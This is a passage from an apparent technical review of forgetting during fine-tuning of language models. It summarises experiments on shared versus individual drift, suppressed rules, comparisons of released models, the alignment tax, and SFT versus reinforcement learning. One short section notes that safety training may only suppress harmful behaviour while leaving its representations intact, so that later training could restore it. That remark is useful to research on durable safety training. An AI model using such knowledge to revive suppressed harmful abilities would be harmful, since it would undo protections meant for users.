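The two γ terms measure how much the shared and individual directions favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The shared term soon falls to nearly zero, because the shared direction can separate the correct half of the answers from the other half but cannot distinguish between answers within it. The shift then grows while the individual term is negative and shrinks once that term becomes positive. When Palit and colleagues removed normalisation from the small memory, recall of the old facts collapsed permanently.

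The timing in the Transformer supports this explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point in recall of the old facts from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. This percentage depends on the setup. With 125 new people instead of 500, the model had learned 89% of the new facts before it began to recall the old ones again.

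The recovery is only partial because each old key also has a small random overlap with particular new keys. These overlaps shift each old state in its own direction, and no term in the equations reverses the shifts, so they cause a lasting decline after the recovery. When the small memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the most similar new key about twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

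### Removing the shared shift

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by separating the shift shared by all the facts from the drift of individual facts. For each attribute, they calculated the average change in the Transformer's scores across all the facts about group A, and subtracted it from every fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse than in the trained model, followed by a recovery. The shared shift brings many facts close to failure, and the individual drift then causes some of them to fail.

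This is strong evidence that the model still stored the facts. The correction for birthplaces, for example, was identical for all 2,000 people, so it could not have supplied any one person's birthplace. The result also held in a more standard Transformer with feedforward layers, where the correction raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters. They tracked 422 ordinary facts, such as where companies have their headquarters. The model recalled 87% of them at the start. In separate runs, the researchers taught it facts about invented people and about real products whose manufacturers it did not know. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to any tracked fact.

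Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, although none of them appeared in the fine-tuning data. For every fact the model began to recall correctly, the right answer had already ranked first among the possible answers, but some other continuation of the text had been more likely. Fine-tuning on documents full of facts made the model more likely to give an answer at all. Accuracy can therefore improve because knowledge the model already had becomes easier to access.

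Recall then collapsed. Because the old questions had many different forms, the researchers could not average their scores as they had done in the small Transformer. Instead, they compared each weight matrix with its original version and removed the single direction that accounted for the largest part of the change, typically about 15% of it measured by squared size. The table shows the share of old and new facts the model recalled with and without this edit:

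| New facts | Training step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, edited | New facts, no edit | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed none of the scores for old facts. At step 400, the edit restored about two-thirds of the recall lost in training on invented people and three-quarters of the recall lost in training on real products. A better edit might recover some of the facts that are still lost.

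The edit also removed some new learning, but it did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. For the products, the edited model at step 400 recalled 66% of the new facts and 79% of the old ones. The unedited model recalled 72% of the old facts when it first reached 66% on the new ones.

Without the edit, the old facts partly returned during training on invented people but never returned during training on products. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker, while an invented person's name gives no such clue. The shared shift would therefore keep helping with the new answers about products, so training would not undo it. However, the two datasets differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

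Preventing the shared shift does not prevent lasting damage. When the researchers blocked the shared direction throughout fine-tuning in the small associative memory, recall of the old facts no longer collapsed. But after 5,000 steps, the model recalled 45% of them, compared with 51% without the intervention. Similarly, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

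### Suppressed rules and drifting representations

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning that removes possibilities without adding anything new to learn. They trained small Transformers on an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol, and rules expand each symbol into two, producing 16 visible tokens after four levels. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable rules, much as "sofa" and "couch" name the same thing. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six.

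Researchers measured forgetting as changes in the model's behaviour and in its internal representations. For behaviour, they counted how often the model used the deleted rules when it generated sequences. For representations, they replaced part of a sequence with an equivalent part built from a deleted rule and checked whether the model still represented the two versions similarly.

The deleted rules quickly fell from half of all rules the model used to almost none, but its internal representations stayed nearly the same for orders of magnitude more training steps. During this period, the model could still predict what followed a context written with deleted rules, provided that the continuation used the remaining rules.

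Eventually the representations deteriorated as well. Luo and colleagues attribute this to random variation between training batches. Adam, the optimiser they used, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. If the steps all point the same way, the weight moves a distance of about ηt after t steps. If their directions vary at random, they partly cancel and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

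$$t_{\text{steady}}\approx\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\approx\left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

At a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 100 steps in the same direction or about 10,000 steps in random directions. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it takes about 1,000 or 1,000,000. A low learning rate should therefore lengthen the period in which a model no longer shows an ability but still has the representations that support it.

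The experiments followed both scaling rules. At three learning rates, the time to suppress the deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the representations deteriorated was inversely proportional to its square. In a second test, the researchers changed the loss to stop pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Use of the deleted rules stopped falling, but the representations declined on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented this decline without changing the initial suppression.

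The grammar experiments also show why recovery tests can mislead. Giving the model a context full of deleted rules did not make it generate them again, even while its representations were intact. Relearning the rules took longer the more the model had been fine-tuned, and it began to slow before the representations had deteriorated. Slow relearning can therefore mean that a model has deeply suppressed an ability rather than lost it.

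After the initial suppression, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. After the representations had deteriorated, it kept an advantage only on top-level rules. This comparison used only one random seed.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 34-million-parameter model trained on passages that mixed English and French sentences. When they continued training on English alone, the model stopped writing French well before step 100. They also compared its internal representations of French sentences with those of the same sentences with the words shuffled. These should differ if the model represents the meaning of French. They did differ until about step 100, then became increasingly alike.

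Retraining on both languages led to the same conclusion. The model recovered its French almost immediately when retraining began from step 100 of the English-only training, but from step 1,000 or later it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French. An English–Turkish version gave similar results, although it used only one fine-tuning seed. Larger models trained to write code in a particular format showed a separation between suppression and deeper loss only in some cases, so the delay between the two may be short or absent in other kinds of fine-tuning.

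### Shared and individual losses

In Palit and colleagues' experiments, a single episode of fine-tuning causes both a loss shared across many facts and a loss specific to each fact. The shared loss comes from a shift that changes the scores for many facts by nearly the same amount. Within group A, this shift is close to the equal-subtraction version of uniform degradation, at least when each correct answer competes with answers from the other half. It causes little loss in group B. The drift that follows differs from fact to fact and lasts.

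A test early in fine-tuning can therefore correctly find that a whole category of knowledge has disappeared, while a later test correctly finds only scattered losses within it. Averaging the losses would combine a temporary problem that affects many facts at once with a lasting one that affects facts individually.

However, shared changes are not always easy to reverse. In their Korean experiments, Han and colleagues subtracted part of the absent tokens' shared drift, but this undid very little of the forgetting. Suppression also does not always reverse by itself. In the grammar experiments, the deleted rules kept becoming less likely for as long as fine-tuning continued.

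The causes of the lasting loss may also differ. Palit and colleagues trace it to errors on new facts, which push each old fact in its own direction. In the grammar experiments, the drift comes from variation between batches and continues after the model has adapted to the new data. Representations at the three levels measured began to deteriorate at similar times, so a slow loss need not affect each item separately.

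These experiments trained models on facts rather than preferences, so extending their results to harmlessness training is an extrapolation that needs a direct test. Harmlessness training might produce a shared shift, since many of its preferred responses are refusals, which resemble one another. If so, the shift might persist, because a harmful prompt helps the model predict a refusal, much as a car's name helps it predict the carmaker.

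### Why storage matters if the answer is still wrong

Researchers should report a model's ordinary performance when judging how useful it is today, because users can't benefit from knowledge the model doesn't produce. A model that recalls 12% of its old facts is a poor source for those facts, even if an edited version could recall more. The available repairs can also remove other knowledge. In OLMo, the edit that brought back many old facts removed more than half of the recalled facts about invented people at step 400.

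Whether forgotten knowledge is still stored matters when someone has to decide what to do next. The bilingual model wrote almost no French at either step 100 or step 1,000, so a user would have noticed little difference. But a developer could have restored its French almost immediately at step 100, while at step 1,000 they would have had to teach it much of the language again.

The distinction also matters when the aim is to make a model forget. A model trained to stop giving dangerous instructions may behave well in ordinary tests and still have the underlying knowledge. Luo and colleagues conclude that safety training may suppress a behaviour but leave the representations behind it intact, so later training could bring them back into use.

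## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

Developers often release versions of a model from before and after a stage of training, so outside researchers can test both. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 such pairs on 12 benchmarks, which they divided into close to 100 subjects. They later added six sets of mathematics problems with written answers instead of multiple choice. Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had between 3 and 32 billion parameters.

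Harmon and colleagues measure forgetting as the share of questions a model answers correctly before post-training but incorrectly after it. They count gains separately because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. For example, instruction tuning barely changed the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on history, law and other liberal arts. Corrected for guessing, the score went from 78.6% to 78.9%, but the model lost the right answer to 5.3% of the questions and gained it on 5.6%.

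### Correcting for lucky guesses

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is then one lucky guess on average. If a model's accuracy before training is a_pre, it gets (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. A lucky guess looks like forgetting if the model gets that question wrong after training. Harmon and colleagues assume that this happens as often as for any other question, at a rate of 1 − a_post:

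$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. The model was wrong on 20% before training, so it guessed about 6.7% correctly. It is wrong on 30% afterwards, so chance accounts for 0.067 × 0.30, or 2 percentage points. If no answers changed from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10 points and corrected forgetting is 8. The first version of the paper and the ICLR 2026 version both give "about 6%" for this example, which does not match the paper's formula.

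Raw forgetting can also exceed the net fall. If the model in the example gained correct answers on 5% of the questions, it must have lost them on 15%, and corrected forgetting is 13 points. The formula subtracts the same 2 points from the gains.

The correction may well be too small, because a model that doesn't know an answer before training often doesn't know it afterwards either. Suppose a model scores 80% and training changes nothing. It knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the rest, getting another 6.7% right by luck. If it makes new guesses on the second test, three-quarters of those lucky answers become wrong, which is 5% of all questions. The correction subtracts only 1.3 points, so a model that forgot nothing appears to have forgotten 3.7%. The error is smaller if the model tends to repeat its old guesses.

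### Random variation between answers

Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token, so the same model can get a question right in one test and wrong in the next. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each four-option question right, an average of 9% of its answers will go from right to wrong between two tests, even though the model hasn't changed. The correction for guessing removes only 0.3 percentage points of that.

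Harmon and colleagues repeated each test with at least three random seeds, and total forgetting usually varied by less than one point. The totals are repeatable but still include noise, which would add a similar amount to every run. A stricter check counts a question only when two seeds agree before training and two agree after it. In the 90% example, this would reduce apparent forgetting from 9% to about 1%. The stricter measure correlated highly with their main one across subjects and showed the same trends, so random variation is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

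They did not compare a model with itself, which would have measured the noise directly. The closest substitute is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning seems to have left almost unchanged. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3% and its gains were 1.4%, so noise probably adds no more than about a percentage point for other strong models of that size. It may add more for smaller models that answer less consistently.

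### Losses and gains at each stage

The table shows selected results as percentages of all multiple-choice questions, corrected for guessing. The "known before" column estimates how many answers the model knew before training, which is also the most it could forget.

| Training | Model after training | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
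| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ 32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | R1-Distill Llama 8B | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning training on little data | s1.1 7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
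| Reasoning training on little data | s1.1 32B | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training on much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning training on much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training on much data | OpenMath2 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low when it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. By this standard, most of the losses were low or moderate. But the percentages are shares of all questions, including those the model could not answer before post-training. Instruction tuning made the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forget 8.5% of all questions, which counts as low, although that was about a sixth of the questions it could answer before.

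Continued pretraining, which trains a model to predict more text from one field, brought few gains in other fields. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5 lost 20.0% of the liberal arts questions and gained 1.6%. Instruction tuning usually brought larger gains, partly because tuned models need less careful prompting to give answers they have already learned.

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out its working before it answers. When applied to a base model, it generally caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning but produced larger gains. Qwen2.5-Math Instruct was an exception, with 21.4% forgotten, compared with only 8.7% for R1-Distill Qwen 7B, another reasoning model trained from the same mathematics model. Harmon and colleagues traced the larger loss mainly to answers that ignored the prompt's instructions. Some of these answers contained random text in several languages.

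Reasoning training on small datasets caused forgetting of 2.6% to 7.7%. With large datasets, forgetting ranged from 1.3% for INTELLECT-2 to 28.8% for OpenMath2. Forgetting was severe in OpenMath2, whose estimated knowledge fell from 54.5% to 21.1% after training on mathematics. Harmon and colleagues classify OpenMath2 as trained from an instruction-tuned model, but its starting scores match those of the Llama 3.1 base model.

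### Culture, knowledge and mathematics

The losses varied widely by subject. Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 forget 25.3% of the questions in the culture category and 20.6% in the knowledge category, but only 5.9% in science and technology. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 16.5%, 15.0% and 5.4%. In multiple-choice mathematics, the Qwen model lost 4.2% and gained 19.0%.

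The categories are narrower or more mixed than their names suggest. Culture consists of two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films. Knowledge combines two MMLU subjects with a story comprehension test and an object-counting task. Harmon and colleagues also grouped the tests so that those in the same category showed similar trends in forgetting and gains, so some of the contrast between categories comes from the grouping itself.

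The prompts may have contributed too. Prompts for the base models included worked examples, because without them the models often answered in the wrong format. The tuned models received only instructions, so the lack of examples may explain part of their loss in culture. On MMLU, the tuned models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the base models had to answer directly. Because MMLU supplies seven of the nine tests in the multiple-choice mathematics category, part of the gain there may come from writing out the reasoning.

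Comparisons that start from an instruction-tuned model largely avoid this problem, since both models get the same instructions. After reasoning training, for example, OpenThinker3 7B's corrected score fell from 45.3% to 23.3% in culture, but rose from 60.4% to 76.3% in logic and from 28.9% to 66.0% on written mathematics problems. These opposite changes are strong evidence against uniform degradation across abilities, because no rescaling can turn them into an equal decline.

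The evidence within a category is much weaker, because an equal loss of margin on every question could still explain which answers flipped. Harmon and colleagues report rates by category, but they released their results for every question, so others could check whether different models lose correct answers on the same questions.

### Model size and merging

Larger models generally forgot less. After instruction tuning, forgetting in Qwen2.5 fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. After continued pretraining on code, forgetting showed no such steady decline, with 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% at the four sizes from smallest to largest. But larger models also had more knowledge to lose, and as a share of what each model knew, forgetting fell with every increase in size, from 17% to 9% after instruction tuning and from 13% to 9% after training on code. Less random variation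 in the answers of larger models might explain some of this decline. Luo, Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend in 2023.

Harmon and colleagues also tried to recover lost abilities by merging, which averages the weights of the models from before and after training:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

Merging worked modestly for OpenThinker 7B, which predates OpenThinker3 and was trained from the same starting model. On MMLU, the starting model had a corrected score of 66.1% and OpenThinker 7B had 60.0%. A merged model with α at 0.8 reached 67.3%.

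Merging OpenThinker3 with the same starting model failed badly. Each model alone answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, but the merged versions answered less than a third correctly. They often repeated words or numbers without giving a final answer. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the weights of the two models were too far apart. Training had changed OpenThinker's weights by 1.8% of their original norm, and OpenThinker3's by just over 20%.

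Merging Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, whose weights had changed by 87%, with its base model also failed. The detailed scores for this merge are doubtful, however, because the starting scores in the tables match those of Qwen2.5-Coder and its instruction-tuned version instead of the two models that Harmon and colleagues name.

OpenThinker3's weights moved more than ten times as far from the shared starting model as OpenThinker's did, but OpenThinker3 forgot fewer of the questions (8.4% compared with 12.6%). This fits the theory that forgetting depends on the direction of the change in weights as well as its size.

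### Answers lost during training

Comparing two released models misses anything learned and then lost between them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, therefore tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end. They call this temporal forgetting, and distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting because overall performance improved during training. According to Harmon and colleagues, the effect appeared in models of different sizes and after both SFT and reinforcement learning.

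This measure gives a model several chances to be right before the final test, so unstable answers can inflate it. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem stays at 30% across eight checkpoints. It has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in the first seven tests and a 70% chance of failing the last. The problem would therefore count as forgotten 64% of the time, with no change in the model's ability.

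Li and colleagues use the variation between checkpoints to get better answers. Their method, temporal sampling, divides a fixed number of attempts among several recent checkpoints instead of taking them all from the last one. It can benefit from forgetting but doesn't require it, since different checkpoints may make different mistakes.

### Why laboratory studies report more forgetting

Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier studies of forgetting in language models and rate the losses as high in seven. They conclude that common training methods cause far less forgetting than laboratory experiments suggest. Some of this contrast comes from their labels, because they rate a fall of about 10% on MMLU as high in an earlier study but would call 10% forgetting in a released model moderate. There is still a real difference, since many of the released models gained more correct answers than they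 lost, whereas the earlier experiments often found that average scores fell.

The best-supported explanation is the variety of the training data. Harmon and colleagues found more forgetting in reasoning models trained only on mathematics or code than in those trained on a mixture. Among three 7-billion-parameter models that started from Qwen2.5 Instruct, forgetting was 17.7% in Nemotron Code Reasoning, which was trained on code, and 8.4% and 12.6% in the two OpenThinker models, which were trained on broader data. A broad mixture can act as a form of replay if it includes material similar to the model's earlier training data.

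But these models also differed in the amount of data and how they presented their answers. The Nemotron models often put the answer inside Python code, where an ordinary scoring program can miss it. Harmon and colleagues used another language model to find these answers, which reduced the most extreme losses but didn't change the general trends.

Model size explains less, since some of the severe losses in laboratory studies occurred in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, while several released models with 3 to 8 billion parameters forgot little. The amount of data does not fully explain forgetting either. Small datasets caused little forgetting, but large ones caused anything from almost none to a great deal.

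Harmon and colleagues did not test learning rate, which is a plausible cause. Raising it increased forgetting in the controlled experiments on OLMo, and developers who tune it carefully may avoid much of the damage. To measure its effect, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same data at different rates. Public pairs of models rarely allow this because several parts of the training change at once. The names of the stages can also be misleading. For example, Llama 3.1 Instruct went through preference training as well as supervised fine-tuning.

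The choice of tests also affects how much forgetting researchers find. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests called CapTrack to study several post-training methods in models with up to 80 billion parameters. They found pronounced changes in the models' robustness and default behaviour as well as in their knowledge. Multiple-choice questions would miss many of these changes.

Released models could show little forgetting even if training often causes severe losses, because developers usually try several versions of a model, test them on well-known benchmarks and release one that does well. The merged OpenThinker3 models, which repeated themselves without answering, would not have passed such a test. Developers probably select less for general knowledge when releasing specialised research models such as OpenMath2 and Nemotron Code Reasoning, which had some of the largest losses.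 The narrow training data of these models could also explain their larger losses, and measuring how much selection contributes would require the developers' unreleased versions.

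## What preference training and reinforcement learning do to earlier abilities

Developers noticed early that training a model on human preferences could make it worse at ordinary language tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and translation from French. Researchers call such losses the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it with a form of replay, adding gradients from pretraining text to each reinforcement-learning update. This removed much of the loss but not all, and human raters liked the model's responses as much as before.

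Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the alignment tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. They tuned it on shared chatbot conversations, then on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, and compared its abilities before and after the second stage. Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and is trained with SFT on the one a reward model scores highest. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

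As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while commonsense question answering first improved and then declined. These opposite changes early in training are further evidence against uniform degradation.

Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and using LoRA all reduced forgetting, but they reduced the reward too. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between forgetting and reward than nearly every other method. Averaging also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when Lin and colleagues replayed four times as much pretraining text as there was RLHF data. That text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it probably missed much of what the model had learned.

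The best amount of averaging differed between layers. In the layers nearest the input, averaging improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, perhaps because the two kinds of task use the same basic features of words. Lin and colleagues therefore divided the network into blocks and chose a separate mixing ratio for each.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

These results don't show whether reinforcement learning causes more forgetting than SFT. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). After each training run, they tested the model on the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests.

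For SFT, the models learned from correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues mainly used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question from the current model and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They also tried REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers within a group. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others in percentage points, with a negative loss meaning an improvement.

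| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| Llama 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
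| Qwen 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 | 11.9 | −0.1 |

On the puzzles, both models improved more than twice as much with GRPO as with SFT, and GRPO caused no loss on other tasks on average. The two methods are harder to compare on instructions because SFT produced the larger gain there, which may partly explain why it also caused more forgetting. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the models then learned less, even after ten passes through the data instead of two.

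Some of the lost performance may be recoverable. The Llama model's win rate in a test of chat responses fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the puzzles, but was 42.0% after GRPO. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped responding normally to chat prompts, which could happen without losing the knowledge behind its old answers. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the lost performance could be recovered.

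In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached the same conclusion with Qwen 2.5 3B, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on six earlier benchmarks barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. The difference also appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

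When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off.

### Fresh answers from the model itself

Training data is on-policy when the current version of the model being trained generates the responses. GRPO uses on-policy data and ordinary SFT doesn't, but GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, weights each answer by how its reward compares with the others in its group, and often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Both teams tried to find out which of these differences reduces forgetting.

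Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions using only correct answers sampled from the current model. This method resembles SFT on fresh data because it never trains against wrong answers, yet it preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. They also tried SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers. SimPO does train against wrong answers, but it caused forgetting similar to that from SFT.

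In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE also caused little forgetting in most cases, so the comparison within groups can't be the main protection against it.

SFT on a model's own answers can still cause forgetting if the answers are collected only once, before training. When Chen and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model this way, using only correct answers, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks while learning general knowledge, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. But when they trained two Qwen models on new answers collected from each model at the start of every pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and was at least as accurate as it was with the larger model's answers. Both methods use the reward only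 to filter out wrong answers, so the difference came from keeping the answers current.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the benefit by the fact that a task often has many correct solutions, some much closer to the model's existing behaviour than others. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This is the log of the ratio between a response's probability under p and its probability under q, averaged over responses y drawn from p. It is zero when p and q are identical, and swapping them usually changes the value.

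Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. All three of these updated models would be perfectly accurate:

| Updated model | First correct answer | Second correct answer | KL divergence from the updated model to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original proportions | 80% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Gives only the first answer | 100% | 0% | 0.92 |
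| Gives only the second answer | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Sampling from the model and keeping the correct answers leads to the perfect solution closest to the original model. SFT leads to whichever answers the dataset contains. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect solution under certain mathematical conditions. Neural networks don't generally satisfy those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

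### Two directions of KL divergence

Chen and colleagues start from a puzzle about the two directions of KL divergence. If π* is the ideal model and π is the model in training, SFT minimises KL(π*‖π), known as forward KL. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π*), known as reverse KL. The difference matters when π can't match π* exactly. For example, suppose the ideal model divides nearly all its probability equally between answers A and B, and we have to choose between two imperfect models:

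| Model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL heavily penalises a model for nearly ignoring B, so it favours the spread-out model. Reverse KL penalises a model for giving answers that the ideal model rarely gives, so it favours the concentrated one. If A is old knowledge and B is a new task, we might expect SFT to keep both and reinforcement learning to abandon one for the other, the opposite of what happened in the experiments.

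To resolve this, Chen and colleagues simulated responses as points on a line. The ideal model has a large hump of probability around −3, representing old knowledge, and a smaller one around 3.5 for the new task. They trained each model until its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model in training had only one hump, near the old knowledge, forward KL caused less forgetting than reverse KL, as usually expected. Overlap with the old hump fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL.

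The result changed when the model started with two humps, one near the old knowledge and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare hump to the new task and left the old one largely unchanged, whereas forward KL reduced the overlap with the old hump by 0.12. Forward KL trains only on examples from the new task, so it shifts probability from the old hump to the spare one. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the two-hump case because they already have many ways of responding.

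Reinforcement learning lost this advantage when the new task was far from the spare hump. The distance was 3 units in the main simulation, and at 4 to 6 units reverse KL increasingly caused forgetting too. The simulation also omits the effect of shared weights, which is an important part of the problem. Its old and new answers compete for the same probability, but a language model has a separate set of probabilities for every prompt, and training on arithmetic puzzles affects its answers to safety questions through the weights they share.

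### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues make the stronger claim that the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets, regardless of the training method. If this holds, developers could estimate forgetting without testing old abilities.

They tested this mainly on a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so the task had many perfect solutions. They then trained it further on the digits alone. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activity explained about half.

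SFT on labels calculated to solve the digit task with the smallest possible KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that SFT causes forgetting because of the answers it usually trains on, and that its loss does not make forgetting unavoidable.

The relationship was weaker in language models, where KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, tasks and methods, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. When their 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned general knowledge from another model's answers, it moved further from the original than when it learned from its own (a divergence of 48.4 compared with 39.3), but it lost less on other tasks (28.9 points compared with 34.6).

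The two results do not quite contradict each other. Chen and colleagues pooled tasks on which the divergence ranged from below 1 to above 1,000, and a single correlation can understate the relationship within each task. They also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. In every setting they tabulated, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss. KL divergence is therefore useful for distinguishing GRPO from SFT, but less reliable for ranking different kinds of SFT.

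The alignment tax is also evidence against the claim that on-policy data prevents forgetting. InstructGPT learned from its own current responses, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and still lost abilities. Lin and colleagues' model generated new responses in every cycle, much like the successful version of SFT in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and still got worse at translation and reading comprehension.

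The kind of reward may explain the difference. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. rewarded answers that a program could check, which a model can often learn to produce by giving some of its existing answers more often. A reward model for helpfulness instead scores the style and content of every response, and its score can keep rising after the responses are good enough, so training may move the model further from its original behaviour. None of these experiments varied only the kind of reward, so this explanation is untested.

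### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO in turn

Post-training often combines SFT and DPO, and the later stage can undo part of the earlier one. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that this can happen however long both stages last. Their theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, as when a developer gives an already aligned model some new skill. They judge the final model by a weighted sum of both losses,

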